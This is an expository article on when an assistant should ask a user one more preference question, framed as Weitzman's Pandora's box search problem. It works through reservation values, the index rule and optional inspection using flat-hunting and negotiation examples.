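# Deciding whether to ask a person about one more option: preference questions as costly inspections in Pandora's box

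## The decision to ask, and what the box model assumes about it

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants in order to choose well on their behalf. Doctors, estate agents and computer programs all do it. Answers improve the choice, but every question takes some of the person's time and attention, so the chooser also has to decide when to stop asking. One way to decide comes from the economics of search. In a problem that economists call Pandora's box, a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and in the end keeps one prize. The problem has a short, exact solution, and asking a person a question looks a lot like opening a box, though how closely the two match depends on how people answer.

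### One flat in hand, another to ask about

Suppose an assistant is looking for a flat for someone moving to a new city. It has shown her a flat by the canal, and she has told it what she thinks. It has also found a flat near the station, which she has not seen. The assistant could book the canal flat now, or it could first send her the details of the station flat and ask what she thinks of it. Assistants built on large language models increasingly ask users questions before recommending anything, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a search for an apartment in Chicago among its test scenarios.

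Both flats are candidates, meaning options the assistant could recommend or choose for her. A candidate's value is a number that measures how good it is for her. Suppose the canal flat's value is 70.

The assistant knows the station flat's rent, size and street, and perhaps what similar people have liked, but not what the flat is worth to her. It thinks there is a six in ten chance that the trains would bother her, making the flat worth 40, and a four in ten chance that she would love the short commute, making it worth 90. This probability distribution over a candidate's value, before the assistant asks any question, is called the prior. Its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, is 60.

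Reading the details and forming an opinion would also be a burden to her. The question cost measures that burden in the same units as value, and we assume it is 2 points here. The shared scale makes it possible to weigh a slightly better flat against a slightly more tiresome evening. The fallback is the best choice available if the assistant asks nothing more, which here is the canal flat, at 70.

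Going by expected values, the assistant would book the canal flat without asking, since 70 beats 60. But an answer might change the booking. If she values the station flat at 40, the assistant still books the canal flat. If she values it at 90, the assistant books the station flat instead, and she is 20 points better off. The chance of this is 40%, so the expected gain is 8 points. This is the question's value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final choice from an answer, before subtracting the question cost. It depends on the fallback as much as on the uncertainty. If the canal flat were worth 95, no answer about the station flat could change the booking, so the question would have no value.

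### Single questions and sequences of questions

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace the value of information in decision analysis to Ronald Howard's 1966 work, which dealt with information in general. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied the idea to questions about a person's own preferences, using prenatal testing as their example. Two tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome, but both raised the risk of miscarriage, so the right advice depended on how a woman weighed one outcome against the other. Clinicians had often used a single set of values for all patients, and so recommended testing to all women over 35.

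Chajewska and colleagues' program started instead with a prior estimated from other patients' recorded preferences. It asked the question with the highest value of information, updated its estimate with the answer, and repeated this until the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a set threshold. The model had 108 possible outcomes, but on data from 51 women the program needed an average of between 2.3 and 9 questions, depending on the woman's age and the strictness of the threshold, because most of what a woman could say about her preferences had no bearing on her decision.

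That program used a threshold to decide when to stop and assigned no cost to individual questions. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave every question a cost to reflect its mental burden and the time it takes, and allowed for a fixed probability of a wrong answer. He also objected to choosing questions one at a time and gave a counterexample.

In one example, six items are arranged in a ring. A person loves two neighbouring items, which she values at between 0.9 and 1, and cares little for the other four. The assistant has no idea which pair she loves. It can choose any of six gambles, each of which yields one of two neighbouring items with equal chance, or a safe seventh item worth 0.7 to 0.8 to her. Before choosing, it can ask whether she loves a particular item. Even a yes leaves two pairs possible, and the best gamble then has an expected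 value of 0.725, below the safe item's 0.75. No single answer changes the choice, so each question on its own has a value of information of zero. An assistant that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe item. Yet two or three reliable answers would identify the pair, and the matching gamble would give her about 0.95.

An assistant that follows what may be called the one-step rule asks only if some single question has a value of information above its cost, ignoring later questions. Recent work on language-model assistants still relies on this kind of shortcut. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an assistant ask about a flight or a purchase only if the expected gain exceeds the user's effort, and they compute the gain one question at a time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via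 Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compare asking with acting at once, assuming the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer.

The reason is computational. Finding the best sequence of questions requires working out what to ask after every possible run of answers. With twenty flats left to ask about, more than a million sets of flats could remain at some later point, and for each set the best next question depends on what the person has said so far. Chajewska and colleagues called the full calculation intractable, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say the same of exact planning today. Krause and Guestrin proved that, even in fairly simple probabilistic models, choosing the best observations to make belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be significantly harder than the well-known NP-complete ones. But they found efficient methods for the special case where the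 unknown quantities form a chain and each depends directly only on its neighbours.

So a rule that was both simple and exact would be worth having, even if it applied only under special conditions.

### Pandora's box

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, described a problem for which such a rule exists. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a prize inside. She knows the fee for opening each box and the probability distribution of its prize, but not the prize itself. *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (2025) describes the fee and the distribution as written on the box's label, with the value inside. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and pays each fee as she goes. She can stop at any time and keep only the largest prize she has found, or a fallback reward that was available from the start if no prize was better.

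Weitzman had several kinds of search in mind. A worker looks for a better job while keeping the current one, whose wage is the fallback. A shopper visits stores looking for a low price. A research department develops competing technologies but will use only one. His version also allows for a delay between paying the fee and seeing the prize, which we can leave out when modeling a question about a flat.

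He, too, noted that working out the best move for every set of closed boxes and every best prize so far would be a task "of unwieldy proportions" unless there were few boxes. His solution avoids this by giving each box a single number that depends only on that box's label. These numbers determine which box to open next and when to stop.

In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (2015), Baarslag and Gerding treated questions to a user as box openings. They studied a program that negotiates on someone's behalf and may ask her what a possible deal is worth to her, and they showed that Weitzman's rule then selects the questions. In the flat example, the station flat is a closed box and its value to the person is the prize. The label gives the prior and the question cost, and asking her opens the box. The canal flat is a prize already seen, so the assistant can return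 to it if she says she dislikes the station flat. (In a tight housing market the canal flat might be gone by then, a complication Weitzman set aside.) The assistant aims to maximize the value of the flat it finally chooses, minus the total cost of its questions. Pandora pays the fees and enjoys the prize herself, whereas here the person does both and the assistant only decides, so the model also requires an assistant that counts her effort as fully as her gain.

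Baarslag soon moved to a different method. In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) pointed out that the 2015 model covers only single offers that become fully known once the user answers. They wanted to allow other kinds of question, such as whether a deal is worth more than a stated level, so they went back to value of information, looking only one question ahead.

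### What the translation takes for granted

Weitzman called many of his own assumptions unrealistic and warned that the rule depends on them more than one might suppose. One assumption is that the label, here the assistant's prior, is right. An assistant with a poor prior will misjudge which questions are worth asking, however well the person answers them. The other relevant assumptions concern the person's answers, or what the assistant may do without them.

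1. The answer is a number. Pandora reads off a prize on the same scale as the fee, but a person may be able to say only that she prefers the station flat to the canal flat. Baarslag and Gerding accept comparisons too, provided the program can extract a reasonable value from them. *QUIVER* (2026) treats questions that ask for a numerical trade-off as typically more informative than comparisons, and as harder on the person.

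2. The answer contains no error. People misjudge what they want, and according to Chajewska and colleagues a significant percentage give inconsistent answers even after training. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) expects the noise to be worst when two options are nearly equal in value.

3. One question settles a candidate. An open box has nothing more to show, whereas a person who answers twice about the same flat may give two different answers, so that a second question can be worth asking. *Utility Engineering* (2025) deals with such inconsistency by recording the probability that someone picks an option, in place of a single fixed preference.

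4. Candidates are independent. The prize in one box says nothing about the prize in the next, but if the person rejects the station flat because of the noise, every other flat on a busy line becomes less promising as well. In the prenatal case, Chajewska and colleagues expected a woman's values for different outcomes involving a child with Down's syndrome to move together.

5. The order of questions leaves values unchanged. A prize is the same whether Pandora finds it first or last, yet a flat of ordinary size can seem generous after three cramped ones. Research that Chajewska and colleagues cite found a related effect within the questioning of a single person: the values that came out depended on the sequence of odds in the questions.

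6. Each candidate has a fixed question cost. The fee on the label never changes, but the tenth question of an evening is more of a nuisance than the first, and a close call takes more thought than an easy one. Costs can also fall, since a second question in a row about the same outcome is cheaper than one that returns to it later, as Chajewska and colleagues observed. Baarslag and Gerding let the cost differ from one offer to another and left the effect of recent bother to future work.

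7. The assistant must ask about a candidate before choosing it. This is required inspection. Baarslag and Gerding imposed it because an offer the user has not valued might turn out worse for her than no deal. A person may well waive it, by telling the assistant to take the station flat if it looks right, and Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies a searcher who is free to take a box unopened.

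## Applying the stopping rule when answers are exact

If all the assumptions listed above hold, no other way of choosing questions and deciding when to stop does better on average than Weitzman's rule.

### One number for each candidate

The rule compares each candidate with an imaginary fallback. How good would the fallback have to be before a question about the station flat stopped being worthwhile? The answer is the flat's reservation value, written σ (sigma): the fallback value at which the expected gain from asking equals the question cost. With v for the candidate's unknown value and c for the question cost, σ is the solution of

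E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

where E stands for the average under the prior. The term max(v − σ, 0) is the amount by which the candidate beats the fallback. It is zero when the candidate falls short, because the assistant then simply keeps the fallback. As long as c is positive, the equation has exactly one solution.

The station flat is worth 90 with probability 0.4 and 40 otherwise, and the question costs 2. Only a value of 90 can beat a fallback worth more than 40, so the equation becomes 0.4 × (90 − σ) = 2, which gives σ = 85. This is far above the flat's expected value of 60.

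Now take a candidate whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected gain over σ is the integral of (v − σ) from σ to 1, which is (1 − σ)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

σ = 1 − √(2c), for c ≤ 1/2.

A cost of 0.02 gives a reservation value of 0.8, and a cost of 0.08 gives 0.6. If c is above 1/2, σ is negative, so every possible value exceeds it and the equation reduces to σ = 1/2 − c, the expected value minus the cost.

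With these numbers in hand, the assistant follows the index rule:

1. Calculate σ for every candidate it could ask about.
2. List the candidates in falling order of σ.
3. Compare the best value known so far, including the fallback, with the highest σ left on the list.
4. If the best known value is at least as high, or the list is empty, stop and choose the candidate that has this value.
5. Otherwise, ask about the candidate at the top of the list, cross it off, and return to step 3.

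The canal flat is worth 70 and the station flat's σ is 85, so the assistant asks about the station flat. The answers affect when it stops but never the order of the list, so it sorts the candidates only once. Baarslag and Gerding point out that this makes the rule fast even for long lists, since the work grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies the same rule to choosing which AI model should handle an input when estimating each model's value is costly.

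*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a short argument that no other strategy can do better than the index rule. Suppose questions are free, but an assistant that chooses a candidate worth more than its σ must hand over the excess. By the definition of σ, this excess averages exactly c over all possible answers. An assistant that always chooses such a candidate when it finds one therefore hands over, on average, as much as it would have in question costs, and an assistant that sometimes passes one over hands over less. So every strategy does at least as well in this imaginary version as in the real one. But a candidate there brings in only the smaller of v and σ, so no strategy can earn more than the average of the largest of these capped values. The index rule earns exactly this much, because it always ends up with the highest capped value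 and never passes over a candidate worth more than its σ. When an answer exceeds the candidate's own σ, it also exceeds every σ further down the list, so the assistant stops and chooses that candidate.

### When to stop and what to ask first

The stopping test in step 4 is equivalent to checking whether any remaining question is worth its cost on its own. The expected gain from asking about a candidate is E[max(v − y, 0)], where y is the best known value. This gain falls as y rises and equals c when y equals σ, so it is at most c exactly when σ ≤ y. The assistant stops when this holds for every remaining candidate, which is exactly when the one-step rule would stop. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equivalence for programs that tune machine-learning models by trial and error, where each trial uses computing time.

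When answers are exact, if no question is worth its cost now, none will be worth it later. An answer about one flat doesn't change the assistant's beliefs about the others, and it can only raise the best known value, which makes every remaining question less useful. Weitzman's proof uses the same observation. If the best known value is already above every σ, the assistant would stop after one more question, so it only matters whether that question is worth its cost. In Boutilier's ring of six items, one answer made the next question more useful, and the one-step rule missed a much better gamble by asking nothing.

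The equivalence also requires each answer to arrive in full. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) studies searches in which a program gathers information about each option in small increments, each at a cost. Whenever that cost was low, the one-step rule stopped too early, so a policy that looked many increments ahead beat it by more than the cost of an increment. The same problem would arise if a person revealed her opinion of a flat gradually over several questions.

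The one-step rule stops correctly but can open boxes in the wrong order. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example with a fallback worth 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

Opening box 1 has an expected gain of 1/2 × 4 = 2, or 1 after the fee. Opening box 2 has an expected gain of 1/5 × 8 = 1.6, or 0.6 after the fee. The one-step rule therefore starts with box 1. But the reservation values are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the index rule starts with box 2.

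In either order, the searcher opens the second box only if the first is empty. Starting with box 1 earns 11.3 on average and starting with box 2 earns 11.4. Starting with box 2 requires opening more boxes, 1.8 on average compared with 1.5, which costs an extra 0.3. But in one case out of ten both boxes hold prizes, and the searcher then gets 18 instead of stopping at the 14 in box 1, which is worth an extra 0.4 on average.

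The difference of 0.1 is small, but Scully and Terenin note that in other examples the one-step order can do worse by an arbitrarily large amount. The gap is wider in Weitzman's example. One technology would save 55 or 100 with equal probability and costs 15 to develop. Another would save 240 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing, and costs 20. The safer technology has a lower cost, a higher average and a better worst case, but its reservation value is 70, compared with 140 for the risky one. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, leave out Weitzman's development delays and calculate that starting with the risky technology earns 78 on average, while starting with the safe one earns 75.

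All of this assumes that the assistant can keep asking. In Scully and Terenin's example, if the person will answer only one more question, box 1 is the right choice because it has the larger immediate gain. Weitzman warns more generally that his rule does not find the best order when the searcher may open only some of the boxes. This matters for an assistant whose user may lose patience at any moment, because the index rule often starts with a long shot and relies on later questions if it fails.

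### Buying software for Alice

Baarslag and Gerding illustrate the rule with a program that is buying software for a user, Alice. The supplier has proposed offers 1 and 2, so the program can accept either. The program could also propose offer 3, which the supplier would accept with probability 1/2. The program believes that offer 1 is worth between 0 and 1 to Alice, offer 2 between 0.4 and 0.6, and offer 3 between 0.8 and 0.9, with every value in each range equally likely. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2, and each question to Alice costs 0.2.

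The negotiation is nearly over, so if the supplier rejects offer 3, Alice gets no deal. Proposing offer 3 is therefore worth half its value to her plus half of 0.2, which is between 0.5 and 0.55.

| Offer | Worth of choosing it | Reservation value | Gain from one question, minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.125 |

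The formula above gives offer 1 a reservation value of 1 − √0.4. For offers 2 and 3, the cost of the question is more than half the width of the range, so the reservation value σ is below every possible value and equals the average minus the cost. This is 0.5 − 0.2 for offer 2 and 0.525 − 0.2 for offer 3.

Ending without a deal is worth 0.2, which is less than 0.37, so the program starts by asking Alice about offer 1. If she values it above 0.325, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the program asks about offer 3, which is certain to be worth at least 0.5, and proposes it. It never asks about offer 2.

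The program accepts offer 1 with probability 0.675 and asks 1.325 questions on average. After subtracting the cost of the questions, Alice can expect 0.353. No strategy can exceed the average of the largest capped value, which is also 0.353. The one-step rule would start with offer 3, whose immediate gain is slightly larger. It would then stop, because 0.5 is already above the other reservation values, and Alice could expect only 0.325.

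If Alice values offer 1 at 0.34, the program accepts it, even though offer 2 is certain to be worth at least 0.4. It does this because inspection is required, so the program would have to pay 0.2 for a question before it could accept offer 2. Without that requirement, it would have no reason to accept 0.34.

### The simulated negotiations

Baarslag and Gerding also tested the rule on 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible offers each. Every offer had its own prior, either uniform between two random points or a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Ending without a deal was worth 0.25. The program's only information about the simulated opponent was the probability that it would accept each offer. Because the opponents were random, the researchers ran every negotiation ten times. They varied the question cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

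The study compared the index rule with four other ways of asking. One asked about a random offer in every round, and another about all the offers. A third asked about the offers with the highest expected value minus cost, and a fourth did the same but also asked about every offer the opponent made. As an upper limit, the study calculated what a program could earn if it knew in advance which offers the opponent would accept.

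For costs between 0.1 and 0.7, the index rule earned more than all four alternatives, by a statistically significant margin, and came close to the upper limit. When questions were free, it did exactly as well as asking about everything. Its earnings fell as the cost rose, until at a cost of about 0.65 it was best to ask nothing and take the 0.25 for no deal. This threshold is about what one would expect, since even an offer almost certain to be worth 0.9 has a reservation value of only 0.25 at that cost.

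The two strategies based on expected value came second. Baarslag and Gerding say the index rule did better because it can try a risky offer early and move on if it disappoints. But the experiment did not include the one-step rule, so it does not show how much a better order adds when the program already stops at the right time.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers drew each simulated user's values from the program's own priors, and the users answered exactly. Weitzman had already proved the rule optimal under these conditions. The experiment shows that the rule works within a negotiation and that the gains are large enough to detect, but it offers no evidence about real people, whose values may not match the program's priors.

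### Errors in the cost and the prior

An assistant will have to estimate both the question cost and the prior, so it matters how far mistakes in them move σ. Let F(x) be the probability that the candidate's value is at most x. Raising σ by a small amount reduces the expected gain by that amount times 1 − F(σ), the probability that the candidate beats σ. Since the expected gain must stay equal to c, it follows that

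dσ/dc = −1/(1 − F(σ)).

The station flat's value exceeds its reservation value σ with probability 0.4, so each extra point of cost lowers σ by 2.5 points. At a cost of 8, σ is 70, the same as the canal flat, and the question is no longer worth asking. This matches the 8-point value of information found earlier.

Mistakes about the cost matter more for long shots. Suppose the assistant also finds a houseboat that has a 1/10 chance of being one the person would love, which would make it worth 110, and is otherwise worth 40. At a cost of 2, its σ is 90, so the assistant asks about it before the station flat. At a cost of 3, its σ drops to 80, while the station flat's drops only to 82.5, so the assistant asks about the flat first. Weitzman shows that the assistant can use the average cost if the cost is random and unrelated to everything else, but an error in that average still shifts σ most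 for long shots.

Mistakes in the prior matter only if they concern high values. If the station flat's bad outcome were worth 10 instead of 40, its expected value would fall from 60 to 42, but its σ would still be 85. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance of finding a prize good enough to end the search. How bad the bad outcomes are doesn't affect that chance. Spreading out the high values does raise σ.

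A prior that gives too little probability to high values makes σ too low, so the assistant stops too soon. Suppose it has an endless supply of flats, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each question costs 0.02. It should keep asking until it finds a flat worth at least 0.8, which takes five questions on average. If it wrongly believes that the values are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, its estimate of the average is still correct, but its σ falls to about 0.65. It then stops after about 2.8 questions on average, and the person gets an average of about 0.77 after costs, instead of the 0.8 they would get with the correct prior.

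The mistake is also hard to discover, because an assistant that underestimates the remaining flats does not ask about them and so never gets the answers that would correct it. Overestimating them leads to unnecessary questions, but the assistant can use the answers to correct its estimates.

An assistant may end up with narrow priors if it builds them by having a language model play the part of similar people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that language models' simulated survey answers varied less than real participants' answers and used fewer of the available responses. For some questions, the model gave the same answer for every participant. These were survey answers, not valuations of flats, but an assistant that took its priors from such simulations would probably underestimate how much some people love an unusual flat.

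*Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on the expected loss from using wrong reservation values. Any wrong σ would be right for some other question cost. The expected loss is at most the sum, over all candidates, of the differences between these implied costs and the true ones. For example, suppose the assistant thinks the station flat's good outcome is worth 74 instead of 90. It calculates a σ of 69 and books the canal flat without asking. Under the true prior, a σ of 69 would be right for a question cost of 8.4. The true cost is 2, so the loss is at most 6.4 points. The actual loss is 6, which is the 8 points the question would have gained minus its cost of 2.

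Atsidakou and colleagues use this result to learn reservation values from experience. An assistant that serves many people can predict σ directly from a flat's description, without predicting the whole distribution of what the flat might be worth to someone. Under their assumptions, the assistant's average loss per search shrinks towards zero as it completes more searches.

*Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* measures errors in the distributions themselves. If all values lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of a value below any given level is never off by more than ε, the expected loss is at most of the order of nε for n candidates. This bound is useful when the list is short and the prior is good. But with twenty flats and an error of 0.05, nε is 1, the full range of possible values, so the bound guarantees nothing.

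Some programs start with a rough prior and improve it as they go. Xie and colleagues found that the estimates fluctuate a lot at first and can trigger a stop by accident, so in their main experiments they ignored stop signals during the first 20 evaluations. This precaution is reasonable when each evaluation is a computer run, but few people would answer 20 questions about flats to stabilize an assistant's estimates.

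Two papers suggest how an assistant might manage without a prior. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) considers a language model's repeated attempts at the same task when the distribution of answer quality is unknown. No single stopping policy can keep its loss within a fixed limit for every possible distribution, so the method assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, in which the searcher picks the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret compared with someone who knew every value from the start. An assistant could use this approach to guard against a bad prior, but its basic form treats every distribution as possible, so the assistant would have to ignore what it knew about which flats the person was likely to love.

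## Recommending a candidate without asking about it

Alice's program sometimes settles for a poor offer because the model's rules don't allow it to choose a better one that it has not asked her about. Most assistants can make that choice. A travel assistant can book a hotel its user has never seen, and Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, give the example of a firm that hires a promising applicant without an interview. Researchers call this freedom optional inspection. With it, every candidate the assistant has not asked about is also a possible fallback, worth its prior mean, which is the value the assistant can expect from choosing it blind.

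### Alice's purchase again

Chosen blind, offers 1 and 2 are worth 0.5 each. With a 50% chance of acceptance and no deal worth 0.2, proposing offer 3 blind is worth

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525.

The index rule averaged only 0.353 after question costs. Its questions raised the average value of the choices by 0.093, to 0.618, but cost 0.265.

With offer 3 available as a fallback, no question is worth its cost of 0.2. Asking about offer 1 would help only if Alice valued it above 0.525, so the expected gain is (1 − 0.525)²/2, or about 0.113. For offer 2 the gain is about 0.014. Asking about offer 3 itself gains nothing, because proposing it is always worth at least 0.5, the most the program can expect from either of the others.

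Asking several questions would not help either. If Alice revealed all three values for free, the best choice would be worth about 0.646 on average, which is 0.121 more than the blind choice. Even complete knowledge is therefore worth less than the cost of one question. In *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection*, Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026) call this gain over the blind choice the information surplus. They study platforms that sell product reports to AI shopping agents, where the price of a report corresponds to the question cost.

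They also prove a limit for each single question. Whatever the assistant has already learned, it should never pay more to ask about a candidate than

E[max(v − μ, 0)],

where μ is the candidate's prior mean. The assistant could leave the candidate unasked and keep μ available, so a good answer adds at most the amount by which v exceeds μ, and a bad answer adds nothing to what the assistant already had. The limit is 0.125 for offer 1 and lower for the other two. For the station flat it is 0.4 × (90 − 60) = 12, far above the question cost of 2.

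Baarslag and Gerding forbade blind choices to protect Alice from an offer worse than no deal. In their example, only offer 1 carries this risk, with a one in five chance of being worth less than 0.2. The program could propose offer 3 without asking her and never leave her worse off than with no deal.

### When the fallback is too good or too bad

Doval starts with a single candidate and a known fallback. A high enough fallback makes the question pointless, as before. So does a low enough one, because the assistant would almost certainly choose the candidate whatever the answer. She calls the lower cutoff the backup value. Writing it as β, it solves

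E[max(β − v, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average loss the assistant avoids by finding out that the candidate is worse than the fallback. For the station flat, 0.6 × (β − 40) = 2, so β is about 43.3. The assistant should book the station flat without asking if the best other flat is worth less than 43.3, ask about the station flat if the other is worth between 43.3 and the reservation value of 85, and book the other flat if it is worth more than 85. The question is most useful when the other flat is worth 60, the station flat's prior mean, where the expected gain is 12 points.

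A disappointing answer can therefore end the questioning. Zhang and colleagues consider two candidates, each equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, with questions that cost 1. One question is clearly worth asking. If the answer is 10, the search ends. If it is 0, the searcher takes the other candidate without asking about it, since it can't be worth less. Only an answer of 5 makes a second question worthwhile, because the expected gain of 5/3 exceeds the cost.

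In many searches, being able to choose a candidate without asking about it makes no difference. Doval proves that once the best known value is at least as high as every remaining backup value, the index rule is optimal from then on. The canal flat is worth 70, and the backup values are 43.3 for the station flat and 42.2 for the houseboat, so the assistant should ask about these two as before. Blind choices matter most early in a search, before the assistant has found anything good.

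### Why the index rule fails

In Doval's main example, a student has been admitted to two schools and can visit each before deciding. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A visit costs 0.25, and attending neither school is worth 0. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so under the index rule the student visits A first. The table shows the average result of each plan, assuming the student continues optimally after the first visit.

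| Plan | If a visit is required | If a visit is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Attend A without visiting | not allowed | 2.5 |
| Visit A first | 2.5625 | 2.5625 |
| Visit B first | 2.5 | 2.625 |

The best order changes because A, unlike B, is a good school to choose without a visit. If the student visits B first and finds it worthless, A is the better school whatever a visit would show, so the student can attend A and skip the second visit. If B is worth 3, visiting A is worthwhile because A might be worth 5.

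Making visits optional also changes the stopping point. Suppose the student has only school A and an alternative of known value. If visits are required, the student visits A whenever the alternative is worth less than 4. If visits are optional, the student should attend A without visiting when the alternative is worth 2 or less.

The one-step rule, which stopped at the right time under required inspection, can now stop too early. The student can get 2.5 by attending A blind. Visiting B improves on this by 0.5 half the time, which only just covers the cost of the visit, and visiting only A is worth even less. Under the one-step rule, the student therefore attends A blind, although visiting B first would earn 0.125 more. The rule doesn't include the value of a later visit to A, which a good result at B would make worthwhile.

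The best order also depends on what the student already has. If the student could fall back on a place worth 1.75 instead of 0, visiting A first would be better again, by about 0.03. Earlier answers can change the fallback, so an order fixed at the start may not remain the best. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes*, by Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2026), includes an example in which the best order depends on earlier findings even though every candidate has only two possible values.

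An index rule gives each candidate one number based only on its own prior and cost. Doval proves that no such rule is optimal in general, and Scully and Terenin explain why. When inspection is required, a candidate worth asking about with one fallback is also worth asking about with any worse fallback. When inspection is optional, a worse fallback may mean the assistant should recommend the candidate without asking about it, so what it should do with one candidate depends on all the others.

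There are exceptions. Doval shows that if all questions cost the same and the priors have the same mean but differ in spread, the assistant should still follow the order of the reservation values and consider a blind choice only when a single candidate is left. A list of similar flats at similar rents, some more unusual than others, might come close to this.

### How close an assistant can get

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is both exact and fast for every long list. They showed that such a method would also solve the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Finding the best plan is this hard even when each candidate has only three possible values. With only a few candidates and a few possible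 values for each, an assistant can still find the best plan by working backwards from the last question.

Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) showed in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that, under the best plan, the assistant needs to hold at most one candidate in reserve. It asks about the others in a fixed order. If an answer is good enough, it switches to the index rule for all the remaining candidates, including the reserve. If no answer is good enough, it recommends the reserve without asking about it. The student's best plan works this way, with school A in reserve. The hard part is finding the right order for the questions before the switch.

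Both papers also give approximation schemes, which can guarantee any chosen percentage of the best possible result short of 100%, such as 99%. But the computation required grows very quickly as the permitted error shrinks, so these schemes are more useful as proof that good plans can be computed than for planning between two messages to a user.

A more practical method uses what Beyhaghi and Kleinberg call committing policies. Before asking anything, the assistant chooses at most one candidate that it will never ask about. It treats that candidate's prior mean as a fallback and applies the index rule to the rest. It calculates the expected result for each possible choice, including setting no candidate aside, and follows the best plan. With twenty flats, it compares 21 plans. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best plan always achieves at least 63% of the optimum, and Beyhaghi and Cai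 raised this guarantee to 80%. In the student's example, the best committing policy is to visit A first, which achieves 98% of the optimum.

The simplest guarantee needs only two plans:

1. Follow the index rule and never choose blind.
2. Ask nothing and choose the candidate with the highest prior mean.

The better of two simple plans, following the index rule or choosing the candidate with the highest prior mean without asking, achieves at least half the expected result of the best plan. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg prove this by splitting the best plan's expected result into two parts. The first is the value of the candidates it chooses after asking, minus all question costs, which is at most what the index rule achieves. The second is the value of the candidates it chooses without asking, which is at most the highest prior mean. The two simple plans together therefore achieve at least as much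 as the best plan, so the better one achieves at least half. For some lists, neither achieves much more than half.

A guarantee of half the optimum can be weak. If the best plan earns 80 points in Alice's search for a flat, half is 40, which is what the station flat is worth if the trains bother her. The proof also works if the assistant measures every value as a gain over its known fallback, which makes the guarantee stronger. For Alice the second plan is already optimal, so a builder who compared only these two plans would have avoided every unnecessary question.

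### Whether any answer would change the recommendation

Suppose an assistant is about to recommend a candidate with an expected value of m. If it asked a question first, it would recommend the candidate with the highest posterior mean, which is the expected value given the answer. If its current choice would have the highest posterior mean after every possible answer, the person gets the same candidate whatever she says. That candidate's posterior means, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to m, so the question gains her nothing and still takes effort to answer.

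A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change the recommendation. When the assistant can ask several questions, it should apply this test to whole sequences of answers, because one answer may matter only by making another question worth asking. If no sequence would change the recommendation, the assistant should stop asking.

Offer 1 passes the test, and there is a 47.5% chance that Alice's answer about it would change the program's choice, but the average gain is too small to cover the cost of asking. An assistant that asked whenever it was unsure would ask anyway, because offer 1 is by far the most uncertain of the three. Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information rule with hand-tuned alternatives on four kinds of task, including flight booking and shopping. The rule did at least as well as the best of them, and up to 1.36 utility points better when questions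 were costly.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns the test into a benchmark for language-model agents. Each task leaves out facts that only the person knows, and a solver calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The benchmark also includes control cases where the missing fact doesn't affect the plan, to detect agents that ask out of habit.

### When the assistant should ask anyway

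An assistant may need permission even when it is sure what the person would say. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a framework that records permissions separately from the agent's beliefs and changes that record only after a verified act of consent or withdrawal. Under this framework, an assistant that is 99% sure the person would like the station flat still may not sign a lease for her without her permission. Her answer can be valuable even if it doesn't change which flat looks best, because it changes what the assistant may do.

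If she has to study the flat before agreeing to it, giving consent takes her as much effort as giving her opinion, and required inspection is the right model. She can also give permission in advance, for example by telling the assistant to book any flat that meets certain conditions. In Alice's case, permission to propose offer 3 without asking would be worth 0.525 − 0.353 = 0.172 to her, nearly as much as avoiding a whole question.

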